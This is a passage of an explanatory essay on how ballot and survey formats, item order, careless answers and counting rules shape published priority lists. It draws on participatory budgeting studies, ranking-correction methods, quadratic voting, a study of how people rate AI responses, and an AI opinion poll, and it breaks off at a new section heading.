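Gelauff and Goel compared knapsack ballots with ordinary pick-up-to-k ballots from the same voters in 17 elections. The projects people chose cost significantly less on average with the knapsack ballot in 13 elections and significantly more in two. Averaged over all 17, the difference was about 4 per cent of the available budget. But the most expensive project on each person's ballot was significantly cheaper with the knapsack ballot in five elections, significantly more expensive in five, and about the same in seven.

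Gelauff and Goel's explanation is that voters choose their favourites first and then have only enough money left for something cheap. If the budget is $100,000 and a voter chooses a $70,000 playground, she can't add a $50,000 bike path but might add $20,000 worth of benches. With two picks and no cost limit, she could have chosen the playground and the path.

The difference appeared in most elections even when the researchers worked out both kinds of ballot from the same ranking, so some of it is arithmetic. Seeing the costs add up also seems to affect voters' choices. In eight elections, the projects that voters chose on a knapsack ballot cost less on average than those they would have chosen by going down their own ranking until the money ran out. The gap was about 2 per cent of the budget.

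In 16 of the 17 elections, voters saw the knapsack ballot second, so having already voted once could have affected their choices. In the one election with the opposite order, voters also chose cheaper projects on the knapsack ballot, but only 204 voters completed both ballots.

### Can a counting rule make the format matter less?

Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, compared six formats in an experiment with just over 1,800 online workers. Each person voted in one of four elections in an invented city, with 10 or 20 projects from real budgeting votes, and used one randomly assigned ballot. The ballots asked people to pick up to five projects, pick every project worth at least 10 points to them out of 100, fill a knapsack, divide 100 points, rank the projects by value, or rank them by value for money. (The limits of five projects and 10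 points come from *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field.)

Most cities count votes with the greedy rule, which funds projects in order of support and skips any that no longer fit the remaining budget. With this rule, the winning projects often depended on the ballot format. Fairstein and colleagues also tried the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters. A project can win only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares, which leaves them less for other projects. With equal shares, most projects won with all six ballot formats or with none.

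Some of the differences under the greedy rule may be due to chance, because each ballot had an average of only 58 usable voters in each election. The agreement under equal shares may be partly due to project costs. The method rarely funded expensive projects, and Fairstein and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they gave every approved project the same value, whatever its cost. If low cost strongly affects which projects win, changing the ballot will have little effect on the result.

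Voters disagree about which ballot is best. The online workers found picking up to five projects easiest and felt it expressed their preferences best, although it records less than a ranking. This is at odds with the usual view, which *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) summarises as a trade-off between less effort and more detailed answers. Yang and colleagues had 180 students in Zurich vote on the same 24 projects with six different ballots, and ranking five projects was the clear favourite. The students could compare all six ballots, while each online worker had seen only one. Ranking five projects is also much less work than ranking all 10 or 20, as online workers given a ranking ballot had to do.

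The counting rule can also affect how people answer. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that methods designed to give every group its fair share of the budget, such as equal shares, may encourage people to approve only their highest-priority projects. Someone who also approves a popular project may have to help pay for it, even if it would have won without her vote. If voters understand this, they may use fewer of their picks once a city adopts equal shares.

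## Item order and careless answers in ranking questions

Some respondents pick the first acceptable items they see, and others answer without regard to the question. Every counting rule counts these answers as if they were considered judgments, so both habits can change the published list. The order of the items helps determine which ones rank higher as a result.

### The advantage of coming early

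Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, measured this advantage in the 1984 General Social Survey. Respondents picked the three most desirable qualities in a child from a card listing the same thirteen as in the 1980 experiment. Two thirds saw the qualities in the standard order, starting with good manners and ending with being a good student, and the other third saw them in reverse. The table shows the six qualities that moved between the first three places and the last three.

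| Quality | Places on the two lists | Picked when near the start (%) | Picked when near the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st and 13th | 26.4 | 10.1 |
| Tries hard | 2nd and 12th | 19.1 | 14.6 |
| Honest | 3rd and 11th | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| Considerate | 3rd and 11th | 39.5 | 24.9 |
| Interested in how things happen | 2nd and 12th | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Good student | 1st and 13th | 16.4 | 6.5 |

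All six did better near the start, by an average of nearly 12 points. Honesty came first on both lists, but good manners dropped from fifth to eleventh when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom. If the 1980 survey used the standard order, honesty's early place on the card may partly explain why 66 per cent of parents put it in their top three that year.

Item order made almost no difference to which qualities people called least important. They made that choice after reading the list once and removing three items from it.

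Krosnick and Alwin offer two explanations for the early items' advantage. The first is that people think harder about the first items they read, partly because those items set the standard for judging the rest. The second is that many people stop at the first answers that seem good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The second explanation implies a larger effect among people who find the task harder. The early items did gain most among respondents who had no education beyond high school and knew at most six of ten words in a vocabulary test. The survey may have understated the effect, because the researchers dropped the 8 per cent of respondents who gave incomplete answers, and those respondents had less education and smaller vocabularies than the rest.

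Reversing the list changed the correlations between individual qualities but left the underlying scale from conformity to self-direction essentially intact. A researcher studying that scale could therefore largely ignore the order, but a journalist reporting how many people value good manners would need to account for it.

When an interviewer reads a list aloud, Krosnick and Alwin expect the last items to gain instead, because each new item interrupts thought about the one before. But many earlier experiments had found no order effects, and *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) describes the field's findings as largely inconsistent.

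The effect of item order varied across Pew Research Center's online surveys. Lau and Kennedy measured it as the percentage choosing the item shown first minus the percentage choosing the item shown last. Across 21 surveys, it averaged 3 percentage points in 40 select-all questions and zero in 25 forced-choice questions. Those questions differed in topic and length, so the format may not explain the gap. In the 2017 experiment on personal traits, which randomly assigned respondents to a format, the effect was 14.4 points with select-all and absent with forced choice. In the 2018 experiment on family misfortunes, it was between 6 and 7 points with both formats.

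### Ranking down the ballot

Order can also affect a ranking when people ignore the items. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka 2024) distinguishes a position effect, in which a candidate gains from their place on the list, from pattern ranking, in which a voter fills in the grid to make a shape. The simplest shape is a diagonal line, which ranks the candidates in the order listed. Australians call this donkey voting.

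In survey experiments before the 2022 elections, Atsusaka had 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska rank real candidates listed in random order. He estimated 264 effects of list position, some on candidates' average ranks and others on how often people ranked them at all, and 240 were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against order effects than it seems, because the Oakland race had ten candidates. Only about 26 people saw any one of them in a given position, so the test could have detected only large effects.

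Pattern ranking was easier to detect. The Alaskans answered two ranking questions about each race, with the candidates shuffled separately for each question, so hardly anyone saw the same order twice. Yet 31 per cent filled in the same shape both times in the House race, and 37 per cent in the Senate race. If people had ranked by preference alone, about 4 per cent would have repeated a shape by chance.

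Real voters seem more careful. Alaska lists candidates alphabetically in the first of its 40 state house districts, then rotates the order by one place in each later district. This let Atsusaka compare how often voters gave a particular ranking in districts where it matched the ballot order and in districts where it didn't. In the 2022 Senate election, the four rankings he compared were more common where they matched, by 0.6, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points. He concludes that about 0.6 to 3 per cent of ballots may have been donkey votes.

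A voter who ignores the names should follow any order equally often, so it is odd that one gap is five times as large as another. The districts may have differed politically, or the order may have swayed voters who already leaned towards that ranking. The comparison also covers only people who ranked all four candidates, and it detects only the diagonal pattern.

### Estimating how many rankings are random

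Pollsters usually deal with order effects by shuffling the list for each respondent. Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, show that this solves only part of the problem. They had 1,082 American adults rank political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity.

Their method starts by treating the data as a mixture. Suppose that a share *r* of the rankings are random responses, which don't depend on preferences at all, and the rest are real. For any average or percentage that a researcher might calculate from the rankings, the observed figure is then

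$$\text{observed} = (1-r)\times\text{real} + r\times\text{random}.$$

Random responses are rarely spread evenly over the possible rankings. When Atsusaka and Kim asked people to rank four blank lines however they liked, 58 per cent numbered them from top to bottom. On a list with a fixed order, careless answers of this kind would all favour the first item. If 31.6 per cent of respondents answered this way and a quarter of the others really put that item first, 49 per cent of all respondents would appear to rank it first.

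Shuffling the items makes random responses predictable as a group, because it spreads them evenly over all 24 possible rankings. Someone who always works from top to bottom returns the order on her screen, and the computer is equally likely to show her any of the 24 orders. The same is true of someone who always answers in a zigzag or any other fixed pattern.

Random answers remain in the data and pull every result towards what an indifferent public would give. Such a public would give each of four items an average rank of 2.5 and a first-place share of 25 per cent. The share of answers that place an item in the top k likewise moves towards the share expected by chance. If 31.6 per cent of answers to a four-item question are random, an item ranked first in 10 per cent of the other answers will appear to have a first-place share of about 15 per cent, and an item ranked first in 45 per cent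 of them will appear to have about 39 per cent.

To estimate *r*, Atsusaka and Kim asked a second ranking question with a known answer right before or after the first. This "anchor question" had people order four communities from smallest to largest, and the correct answer was household, neighbourhood, city or town, state. The method assumes that everyone who takes the question seriously gets it right. Random responders get it right one time in 24, so the share of correct answers is (1 − *r*) + *r*/24. In the survey 754 of the 1,082 respondents were correct, and solving for the share of real answers gives

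$$1-r = \frac{\frac{754}{1082}-\frac{1}{24}}{1-\frac{1}{24}} \approx 0.684, \qquad r \approx 0.316.$$

About 342 people therefore answered at random. Of these, 328 were wrong and about 14 were right by luck.

The last step is to subtract the random part from the observed result and rescale what is left:

$$\text{real} = \frac{\text{observed} - r\times\text{random}}{1-r}.$$

If respondents ranked four items at random, each item's expected average rank would be 2.5. For more complicated analyses, Atsusaka and Kim instead give less weight to rankings that random responses have made too common and more weight to the others.

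### What the correction changed

In the raw data, enough people seemed to rank party first that it looked about as important as race. After the correction, people rarely put party first. Its average rank was 3.27, compared with 2.60 for religion, 2.49 for race and 1.64 for gender (lower means more important). The correction made the gap between party and gender about one and a half times as large and strengthened the link between ideology and how people ranked their identities.

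Party already had the worst average rank in the raw data, and the correction made its low position clearer. The formula can't reverse the order of two items, because it stretches all average ranks away from 2.5 by the same factor. The same is true of top-k shares and Borda scores. In pairwise comparisons, random rankings split evenly between the two items, which shrinks majorities but doesn't overturn them. If the list is shuffled and the sample is large, careless answers will make priorities look closer together than they are but won't change their order.

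In an ordinary poll, shrinking the gaps between items can still put them in the wrong order by chance. If 31.6 per cent of responses are random, every gap shrinks to about 68 per cent of its real size, and a pollster would need roughly twice as many respondents to detect it equally well.

### When the estimate may be wrong

The method depends on the anchor and main questions getting the same share of random responses, though not necessarily from the same people. The shares might differ if people take a factual question less seriously than one about themselves, find it harder, or suspect a trick. Atsusaka and Kim tried two other anchors. One asked people to put four words in alphabetical order, and the other asked them to put four words in an order that the question spelled out. Both seem easy, yet they gave estimates of 58 and 49 per cent random responses, perhaps because respondents recognised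 them as tests and stopped cooperating.

Using either of those figures would overcorrect the results. One of them would give gender an average rank of 1.14, which is possible only if at least 86 per cent of people put gender first. Atsusaka and Kim therefore recommend an anchor on a related topic that is, if anything, slightly too easy. Underestimating *r* leaves the results too close to indifference, while overestimating it exaggerates people's preferences.

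There is also reason to doubt that all of the 31.6 per cent answered the identity question at random. If they had behaved like the people who ranked blank lines, about 21 per cent of all respondents would have ranked their identities in the order shown. Only 8.8 per cent did, compared with the 4.2 per cent expected if nobody had answered carelessly. Careless people may give more varied rankings when the lines contain words. But some of those who failed the anchor question may have misread it, for example by starting with the largest community, and then answered the identity question sincerely.

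The more familiar remedy is to remove respondents who fail an attention check, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. Two such checks in the same survey gave estimates of carelessness of only 14 to 15 per cent, and removing the people who failed them barely changed the results. Removal works only if the same people are careless throughout, but only about a third of those who failed one check also failed the other. People with postgraduate degrees were less likely than others to fail the anchor, and such differences can distort comparisons between groups.

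Finally, the corrected figures describe only people who gave real answers. They also describe the public if the careless respondents had ordinary opinions but the form confused them. If those respondents instead answered at random because they had no preference among the items, the raw figures already describe the public accurately.

### The layout of the question

The layout affects what a careless answer looks like. If people drag items into place, a careless respondent can submit the list without moving anything. On a grid of buttons, they may click in a diagonal or zigzag. It is less clear that one layout produces more carelessness than another. According to a review by Atsusaka and Kim, Genter and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference between dragging items and typing numbers beside them in the time people took or the rankings they gave. In mail surveys, Smyth and colleagues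 (2018) got more usable answers when people numbered the items than when they marked the most important and second most important in a grid.

Dividing a long list may help more. The World Values Survey splits its twelve national goals into three questions with four goals each. Atsusaka and Kim think this could reduce the effort of answering and perhaps the number of random responses. However, respondents never directly compare goals from different questions.

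### Careless answers and unsettled preferences

A person can read a question carefully and still answer it differently the next time. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated questions in 53 online surveys. The questions usually asked people to choose between two invented candidates, and other questions separated the two versions so that people wouldn't remember the first. On average, 23 per cent gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

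Better wording did little to make answers more stable. Jenke and King rewrote four questions from a major American election survey to remove known faults, such as asking two things at once. Answers became slightly less stable for two of the questions and slightly more stable for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

If 23 per cent of respondents change their answer when a question is repeated, the cause could be carelessness, with 46 per cent choosing at random both times and everyone else giving the same answer twice. It could equally be unsettled preferences, with every respondent giving their usual answer about 87 per cent of the time. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by repeating the question only once.

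Haste explains some of the changed answers, but many people who seem to have read the question also change theirs. When Jenke and King randomly limited people to two seconds, about half changed their answers, the share expected if they had answered by coin toss. With six seconds, the figure fell to 26 per cent. Among people who chose their own pace, it levelled off at about 22 per cent for those who took ten seconds or more. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that people who said beforehand that they were very preoccupied were 13 points more likely to change their answers than people who weren't.

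Political scientists have long disagreed about the remaining changes in people's answers. Zaller and Feldman (1992) found that only 45 to 55 per cent of people gave the same answers to policy questions six months apart; about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. They argued that people hold conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever is on their minds. Jenke and King tested this by putting the same prompt before both versions of a question, which should have brought the same considerations to mind. The answers became no more consistent.

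Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them, and that this was all respondents knew. Respondents then voted for four offices, with the same information each time. Choosing A every time gives the best odds, but 45 per cent chose B at least once. This shows that people don't always pick the candidate they have just been told is probably better. It is weaker evidence of randomness, because someone who votes for A three times and B once may be deliberately, if mistakenly, matching their votes to the odds.

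Atsusaka and Kim repeated the identity question for about half of their sample, and 34 per cent gave a different ranking the second time. That is close to their estimate of the share of random responses. Of those who changed their ranking, 48 per cent had failed the anchor question, compared with 30 per cent of the whole sample. The rest had passed it, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the changes.

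The test also counts any change as a failure, however small. Ana, who values health care at 90 and rents at 88, might swap them between days while keeping schools, crime and roads in place. That would reverse only one of the ten pairs of items, whereas two random rankings of five items differ on five pairs on average. A pollster who repeats a ranking question could use the number of reversed pairs to separate people like Ana, who really do value two items almost equally, from people whose answers don't reflect their priorities.

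## Tests of stated priorities against choices and trade-offs

Repeating a question shows whether people's answers are stable, but a stable answer can be a poor guide to what they do. Several researchers have therefore compared stated priorities with behaviour, or with choices in which people must give up one thing to get another. They tested different formats against different behaviour, so their results cannot be combined into a single ranking of formats.

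People act on their priorities in many ways, and their actions don't all reflect the same concern. Ana might donate to a tenants' group because of her rent increase, vote for the candidate with the best health policy, and sign a petition for more school funding. Behaviour also depends on opportunity. If both candidates have the same health policy, her vote can't show how much she cares about health care, and if she has no money to spare, her not donating is little evidence of how much she cares about tenants.

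The best question format also depends on what the list is for. A format that is good at identifying the people who will act on gun control may still rank the issue too high or too low on a national list.

### Naming a problem and wanting money spent on it

In *Preferences, Problems and Representation*, Jennings and Wlezien (2015) compared two survey measures over time in the United States and the United Kingdom: the share of people naming each issue as the country's most important problem, and whether people wanted the government to spend more or less in each area. They concluded that the two "tap very different things".

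One possible reason is that Wlezien's formula for an important problem uses the size of the gap between what a person wants and what she gets, but not its direction. Someone who thinks the country spends far too little on defence and someone who thinks it spends far too much could therefore both name defence. The share naming defence could stay the same even if everyone who named it wanted more spending in one year and less in another. People may also name a problem because of conditions rather than policy. After a series of burglaries, someone might name crime even if she thinks the police have enough money.

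The difference affects research on whether governments do what the public wants. Jennings and Wlezien found that "most important problem" answers make the link between opinion and policy look substantially weaker than it is, so spending questions are better for studying budgets. But spending preferences are also survey answers, and national figures can't show whether the people who name a problem also want more money spent on it.

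Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that asking for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" produced very similar answers. The "issue" wording may measure importance slightly better, but the answers still mostly followed changes in how serious a problem people thought each issue was.

### Importance inferred from choices between candidates

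If people can report which issues matter most to them, those issues should carry more weight when they judge candidates. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested this using importance questions from two American election surveys in 1979 and 1980. They found no sign that voters gave more weight to the issues they had called important.

Real elections are hard to use for this test because voters choose among a few parties whose positions on different issues tend to go together, and an issue on which the parties agree can't affect anyone's choice. Hanretty and colleagues avoided these problems by inventing the candidates. In January 2018, 6,070 British respondents chose one of five policy positions on each of seven issues, which were drawn at random from a set of 34. They then chose three times between two candidates described only by their positions on three of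 those seven issues.

Hanretty and colleagues needed to know respondents' own positions because opposite reactions to a candidate's position can cancel out. Suppose half the public supports the death penalty, half opposes it, and everyone votes on that issue alone. A candidate who supports it would gain as many votes as she lost, so an analyst who looked only at her average support would conclude that the issue didn't matter.

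From the choices, they estimated how far apart the five positions on each issue were, measured by how much support a candidate lost for holding a position different from the respondent's. The importance score for an issue is

$$\chi = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} \pi_k\,\pi_l\,|\psi_k-\psi_l|,$$

where π is the share of the public that prefers a position and ψ is the position's place on the scale. The score is the average penalty that one randomly chosen person would give a candidate who held the views of another.

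The death penalty and Britain's relationship with the European Union had the highest scores, at 0.85 and 0.84. Six months earlier, the same respondents had named the most important issue in their own words. Europe came first with 31 per cent. Terrorism was second with 13 per cent, following three attacks in Britain in the previous four months. The open answers covered few issues beyond those already in the news. Britain had abolished the death penalty for murder in 1969, and no major party had campaigned on it, so a question about the most important issue would hardly have shown that it could affect votes.

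Oddly, private involvement in the National Health Service came only 23rd out of 34 on the choice-based list, with a score of 0.41, although respondents punished candidates heavily for disagreeing with them about it. The score was low because nearly 80 per cent wanted little or no private involvement, so few people disagreed with one another. With two camps of equal size, 2 units apart on the scale, the score is 1. If 95 per cent of people belong to one camp, it falls to 0.19, even though everybody would punish a disagreeing candidate just as much as before.

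The score therefore combines how much people care about an issue with how much they disagree about it, much as "most important problem" answers combine how much people care with how bad things are. Hanretty and colleagues chose it to identify issues that could divide voters if parties took them up. A health minister who wants to know what the public would least like to lose needs a different measure. Using only the distances between positions would make the health service look more important, but those distances depend on how extreme the five options are.

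Hanretty and colleagues cite marketing studies in which importance inferred from choices of this kind predicted real choices better than people's own importance scores did. But respondents in their study knew only three things about each candidate, so they may have given weight to issues they would ignore in an election.

In experiments with invented candidates, people can also rank several candidates instead of choosing between two. *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) turned each ranking into paired comparisons, which gave more information than a single choice. In two survey experiments, rankings and ordinary choices led to similar conclusions about what people wanted in a candidate or a federal budget, but rankings gave more precise estimates. Adding a third option reduced the standard errors by 12 to 13 per cent, about as much as recruiting 30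 per cent more respondents. With six options the reduction reached 55 per cent, which would otherwise take about five times as many respondents.

The method assumes that people rank consistently and that their preference between two candidates doesn't depend on which others are shown. When respondents ranked six options, fewer than 25 per cent violated the second assumption, and leaving them out hardly changed the results. Robinson and colleagues recommend four options for most studies, because longer rankings are harder to do consistently. Rankings also did better at predicting choices the researchers had held back from the analysis. But those choices were between invented options, so the result doesn't show that rankings come closer to how people vote.

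### Spending a fixed budget of votes

Cavaillé and colleagues looked at what people did with money and effort. In October 2018 they randomly assigned 3,551 American adults to one of three ways of giving their opinions on ten policies, including gun control, a border wall with Mexico and a higher minimum wage. One group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. A second group also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third used quadratic voting, with 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies.

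The number of credits needed for a policy is the square of the number of votes placed on it, so three votes on each of the ten policies would take 90 credits. Someone who wanted seven votes on gun control would use 49 credits, leaving 51, enough for three votes on each of three other policies and two on each of the remaining six.

The rising price is meant to make the number of votes reflect how strongly a person feels. If every vote cost one credit, the best use of the budget would be to put all 100 votes on the issue she cared about most. Under the quadratic rule, suppose that one vote on issue *i* is worth $u_i$ to her and she buys $v_i$ votes. Ignoring the need for whole votes, the next small fraction of a vote costs $2v_i$ credits per vote, so she gets the most from her budget when

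$$\frac{u_i}{2v_i}$$

is the same for every issue. Her votes are then proportional to her strength of feeling, and an issue she cares about three times as much gets three times as many votes.

After the survey, respondents could promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to one of four groups campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Forty won and kept whatever they hadn't donated. Four months later, 1,569 respondents answered the policy questions again and could write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also revise their gift to another participant after learning that this person had donated to groups supporting immigration and opposing gun control.

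Quadratic votes predicted the donations better than ratings did. For both gun control and immigration, the difference in donations between the two ends of the scale was significantly larger with quadratic voting. In the second round, the estimated effects with quadratic voting were at least twice as large as with ratings, though the smaller sample made them less certain. Adding the question about personal importance seemed to help a little, but the improvement over ratings alone was not statistically significant on any of the six outcomes. The second round was also too small to show whether quadratic voting did better than ratings combined with the importance question.

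Ratings did not separate people well because so many chose the strongest answer. On equal pay for women and men, for example, nearly everyone who used the ratings was strongly in favour. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay, so the votes distinguished people with a personal stake in the policy from people who merely agreed with it.

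Part of quadratic voting's advantage comes from Cavaillé and colleagues' decision to compare people at opposite ends of each scale. Reaching the end of the voting scale took seven votes, which used 49 credits, or almost half the budget. The people who did so probably cared more about the issue than the many who picked the strongest rating. A larger difference between the ends helps identify committed people, but it doesn't show how accurately the method would predict a typical respondent's donation. People who had just spent 49 credits on gun control might also have donated partly to be consistent.

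Quadratic voting was also harder on respondents. They had to watch a 90-second video first, and 6 per cent dropped out, compared with 1 per cent in the other groups.

Even plain ratings predicted behaviour reasonably well. Stated importance may be a better guide to donations than to votes, which would explain the apparent conflict with Niemi and Bartels's finding. A donation to a gun control group concerns one issue, whereas a vote for a candidate depends on many issues, party loyalty and judgments of competence. Cavaillé and colleagues compared people who cared more or less about the same issue, so the donations can't show whether quadratic voting puts the ten issues in a better order for the public as a whole.

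### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want from an AI system with the responses they prefer. They used PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The 1,396 people in their analysis first rated the importance of several attributes of AI responses from 0 to 100. They then had a median of six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening message in each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 scored responses.

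Chen and colleagues studied seven of the attributes. They also devised a way to measure each one from the text of a response.

| Attribute | Average stated importance | How the researchers measured it in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | similarity in meaning to the participant's message |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | numbers and capitalised words per 100 words |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | absence of faults such as cut-off or repeated text |
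| Safe | 80.5 | phrases expressing caution |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | phrases that introduce viewpoints |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | variety of vocabulary |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | similarity to the participant's description of herself |

The top three averages are less than 3 points apart, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same score. To separate people's priorities from their general use of the scale, Chen and colleagues measured how far each attribute's score was above or below the person's average. They excluded the 33 people, whose scores showed no relative priorities.

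They then checked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also favoured responses that had more of it. They found almost no connection using the text measures. When someone's priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, a one-standard-deviation increase in the text measure raised the score she gave a response by an average of only 0.08 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

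The result changed when Chen and colleagues scored each model by how helpful, factual or creative other participants had found the responses they chose from it. On this measure, the same difference in priority corresponded to 0.93 extra points. People who cared more about factual answers did tend to favour models that others considered factual.

The text measures were mostly poor substitutes for what people had in mind, so an analyst relying on them alone could have concluded that people don't know what they want or don't act on it. For example, a response with three wrong dates scores the same for numbers as one with three correct dates. Once the researchers allowed for other features of the text, numbers and capitalised words had almost no connection with how factual participants found a response, and cautious phrases had almost none with how safe they found it.

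A weak measure of an attribute can hide a real connection between stated priorities and choices. Suppose that a person's priority for factual answers adds 1 point to her score for each standard deviation of factuality as she perceives it. If the text measure correlates at only 0.1 with that perception, and nothing else links it to her scores, the analyst would find an effect of about 0.1 points. The average effect in the main test had a standard error of 0.08, so the analyst couldn't distinguish this from zero. The apparent gap between stated priorities and choices would then come largely from how the analyst measured factuality.

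The better match with other people's perceptions was at least partly specific to the attribute. The seven perception scores were very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.92, so a general liking for good models could have produced the match. But the connection disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute, such as a priority for safety with perceived creativity. Averaging over many people also makes a measure more reliable, so the contrast with the text measures isn't due only to the difference between perception and text. Chen and colleagues added this comparison after writing their analysis plan and describe it as exploratory.

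Even the stronger connection was small, at 0.93 extra points on a 100-point scale, when the best and worst answers to the same message were typically 52 points apart. Response length, which the importance questions didn't mention, had the strongest connection with the scores. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points.

People's written comments about their conversations predicted how much they valued length better than their relative priorities among the seven attributes, which had no detectable relation to it. People who had asked for shorter rather than longer answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. The list of attributes left out length, even though it affected people's scores, and some people mentioned it when they could write freely. The automatic rules that Chen and colleagues used to find requests about length missed about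 four fifths of them, so the results mainly concern people who made their wishes explicit.

Neither stated priorities nor written requests helped much in predicting an individual's choices. A general model with no information about the person's priorities correctly predicted which of two responses a participant would score higher in 65.8 per cent of pairs. Adding stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding written requests raised the figure by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better general model raised it by 1.11 points. The participants were paid online workers using language models from 2023 with a limit on response length. Newer models or longer histories could give different results.

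## How AI polls and value-setting exercises ask and count

Polls about artificial intelligence use the same question formats as polls about health care or crime, and they often combine several in one questionnaire. One of the largest AI polls is the Anthropic Public Record, which the polling firm YouGov conducted for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results the following June.

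YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, whatever their population, and then weighted the answers so that large states counted for more. This weighting reduces precision somewhat, giving a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, the same as a simple random sample of roughly 27,000 people. Even so, chance can't explain a 12-point gap between two items. Question wording and Anthropic's method of counting answers affect the results much more than sampling error does.

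### Hopes and fears in one survey

Four of the survey's questions produced lists of priorities.

| Question | Task | What counts towards the percentage | Highest figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes for AI | pick three of 17 | being one of the three | curing disease 48, helping people with disabilities 36 |
| Fears about AI | flag harms from a list of 20, then rate them from 1 to 5 | a rating of 2 ("somewhat worried") or more | job loss 64, cognitive dependency 56, misinformation 52 |
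| Areas for government action | say how heavily the government should be involved in each of eight | more than a minimal role | privacy 56, child safety 52, liability for harm 49 |
| Ways to make AI benefit humanity | pick three | being one of the three | legal liability for AI companies 47, safety before growth 44 |

(Cognitive dependency means relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves.)

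The numbers in the first two rows aren't comparable because the two questions used different methods, so Anthropic warns against concluding from them that more Americans fear for jobs than hope for cures.

Respondents could choose no more than three of the 17 hopes, so the shares can add up to at most 300 per cent, and the chance share, which each hope would get if people picked three at random, is 17.6 per cent. Curing disease got 2.7 times the chance share. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, a news report on the survey, three further hopes tied at 23 per cent, which leaves the other twelve with an average of no more than about 12 per cent. Many hopes must therefore have fallen below the chance share. Reducing loneliness was among the lowest, but someone can hope for that and still prefer three other things.

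Respondents could say they were worried about any number of the 20 harms, and most people worried about several. AI "going rogue" had the smallest share of people worried, at 27 per cent, and for every harm except the top three, a majority said they were not worried. The 20 figures must therefore add up to between about 630 and 1,020 per cent, so the average person counted as worried about six to ten harms. If Anthropic had asked for the three biggest fears instead, the total could not have exceeded 300 per cent and most of the figures would have been much lower. If it had asked people to rate their hopes and counted everyone who was at least somewhat hopeful, curing disease would probably have got far more than 48 per cent.

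Careless answers also affect the two lists differently. Random picks pull each hope towards the share it would get by chance. On the five-point scale for harms, the cut-off is so low that someone who clicks at random counts as worried four times out of five, which would inflate the least common fears most. If everybody rated all 20 harms and 10 per cent did so at random, the figure among the rest would be 62 per cent for job loss instead of 64, and 21 per cent for rogue AI instead of 27.

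That calculation depends on how people flagged harms, and Anthropic's description of the question fits two procedures. If people rated only the harms they had flagged, the first step was a select-all question, which could have lowered the figures by several points, as in Pew's experiment with unpleasant experiences. If people rated every harm, mild worries would be more likely to reach the threshold.

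The list of hopes probably understates the appeal of convenience. According to The Decoder, making daily life easier and automating tedious tasks were among the hopes chosen by 23 per cent each. The two are so similar that a shorter list might have combined them. The share of the public that chose at least one could be anywhere from 23 per cent, if the same people chose both, to 46 per cent, if nobody did, which would be almost level with curing disease.

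Legal liability came first among ways to make AI benefit humanity, with 47 per cent, and third among areas for government action, with 49 per cent, but the two questions counted answers differently. The first figure is the share of people who picked liability as one of their top three measures, so they put it ahead of others. The second is the share who wanted heavy government involvement in liability, which would include anyone who wanted it in all eight areas without putting liability ahead of anything.

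### What a stricter cut-off could change

Anthropic found that Americans who disagreed about AI differed mostly in how strongly they held their views. A cut-off just above "not worried" hides this difference because it puts somewhat worried people in the same group as those at the top of the scale.

The published shares are consistent with very different rankings at higher cut-offs. In the table below, the first column of figures comes from the survey and the rest are invented.

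| Fear | Rated 2 or more (%) | 3 or more (%) | 4 or more (%) | 5 (%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | **64** | 30 | 15 | 5 | 2.14 |
| Misinformation | 52 | **44** | **32** | 16 | **2.44** |
| AI going rogue | 27 | 25 | 22 | **18** | 1.92 |

With these numbers, most people who worry about job loss worry only a little, while most who fear rogue AI fear it intensely. Job loss leads at the published cut-off, misinformation leads at the next two, and rogue AI leads among people who chose the top of the scale. Real answers probably differ less in intensity. But job loss leads misinformation by only 12 points, so even a modest difference in intensity could reverse their order at a higher cut-off. Publishing the share of people who chose each step of the scale would show whether it does.

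Job loss and cognitive dependency were also among the main fears in Anthropic's in-depth interviews with 81,000 Claude users around the world, which is some evidence that the order isn't just a product of the list. Because the interviews covered a different population, they support the prominence of the two fears but can't confirm their exact order among Americans.

### Other polls, other leaders

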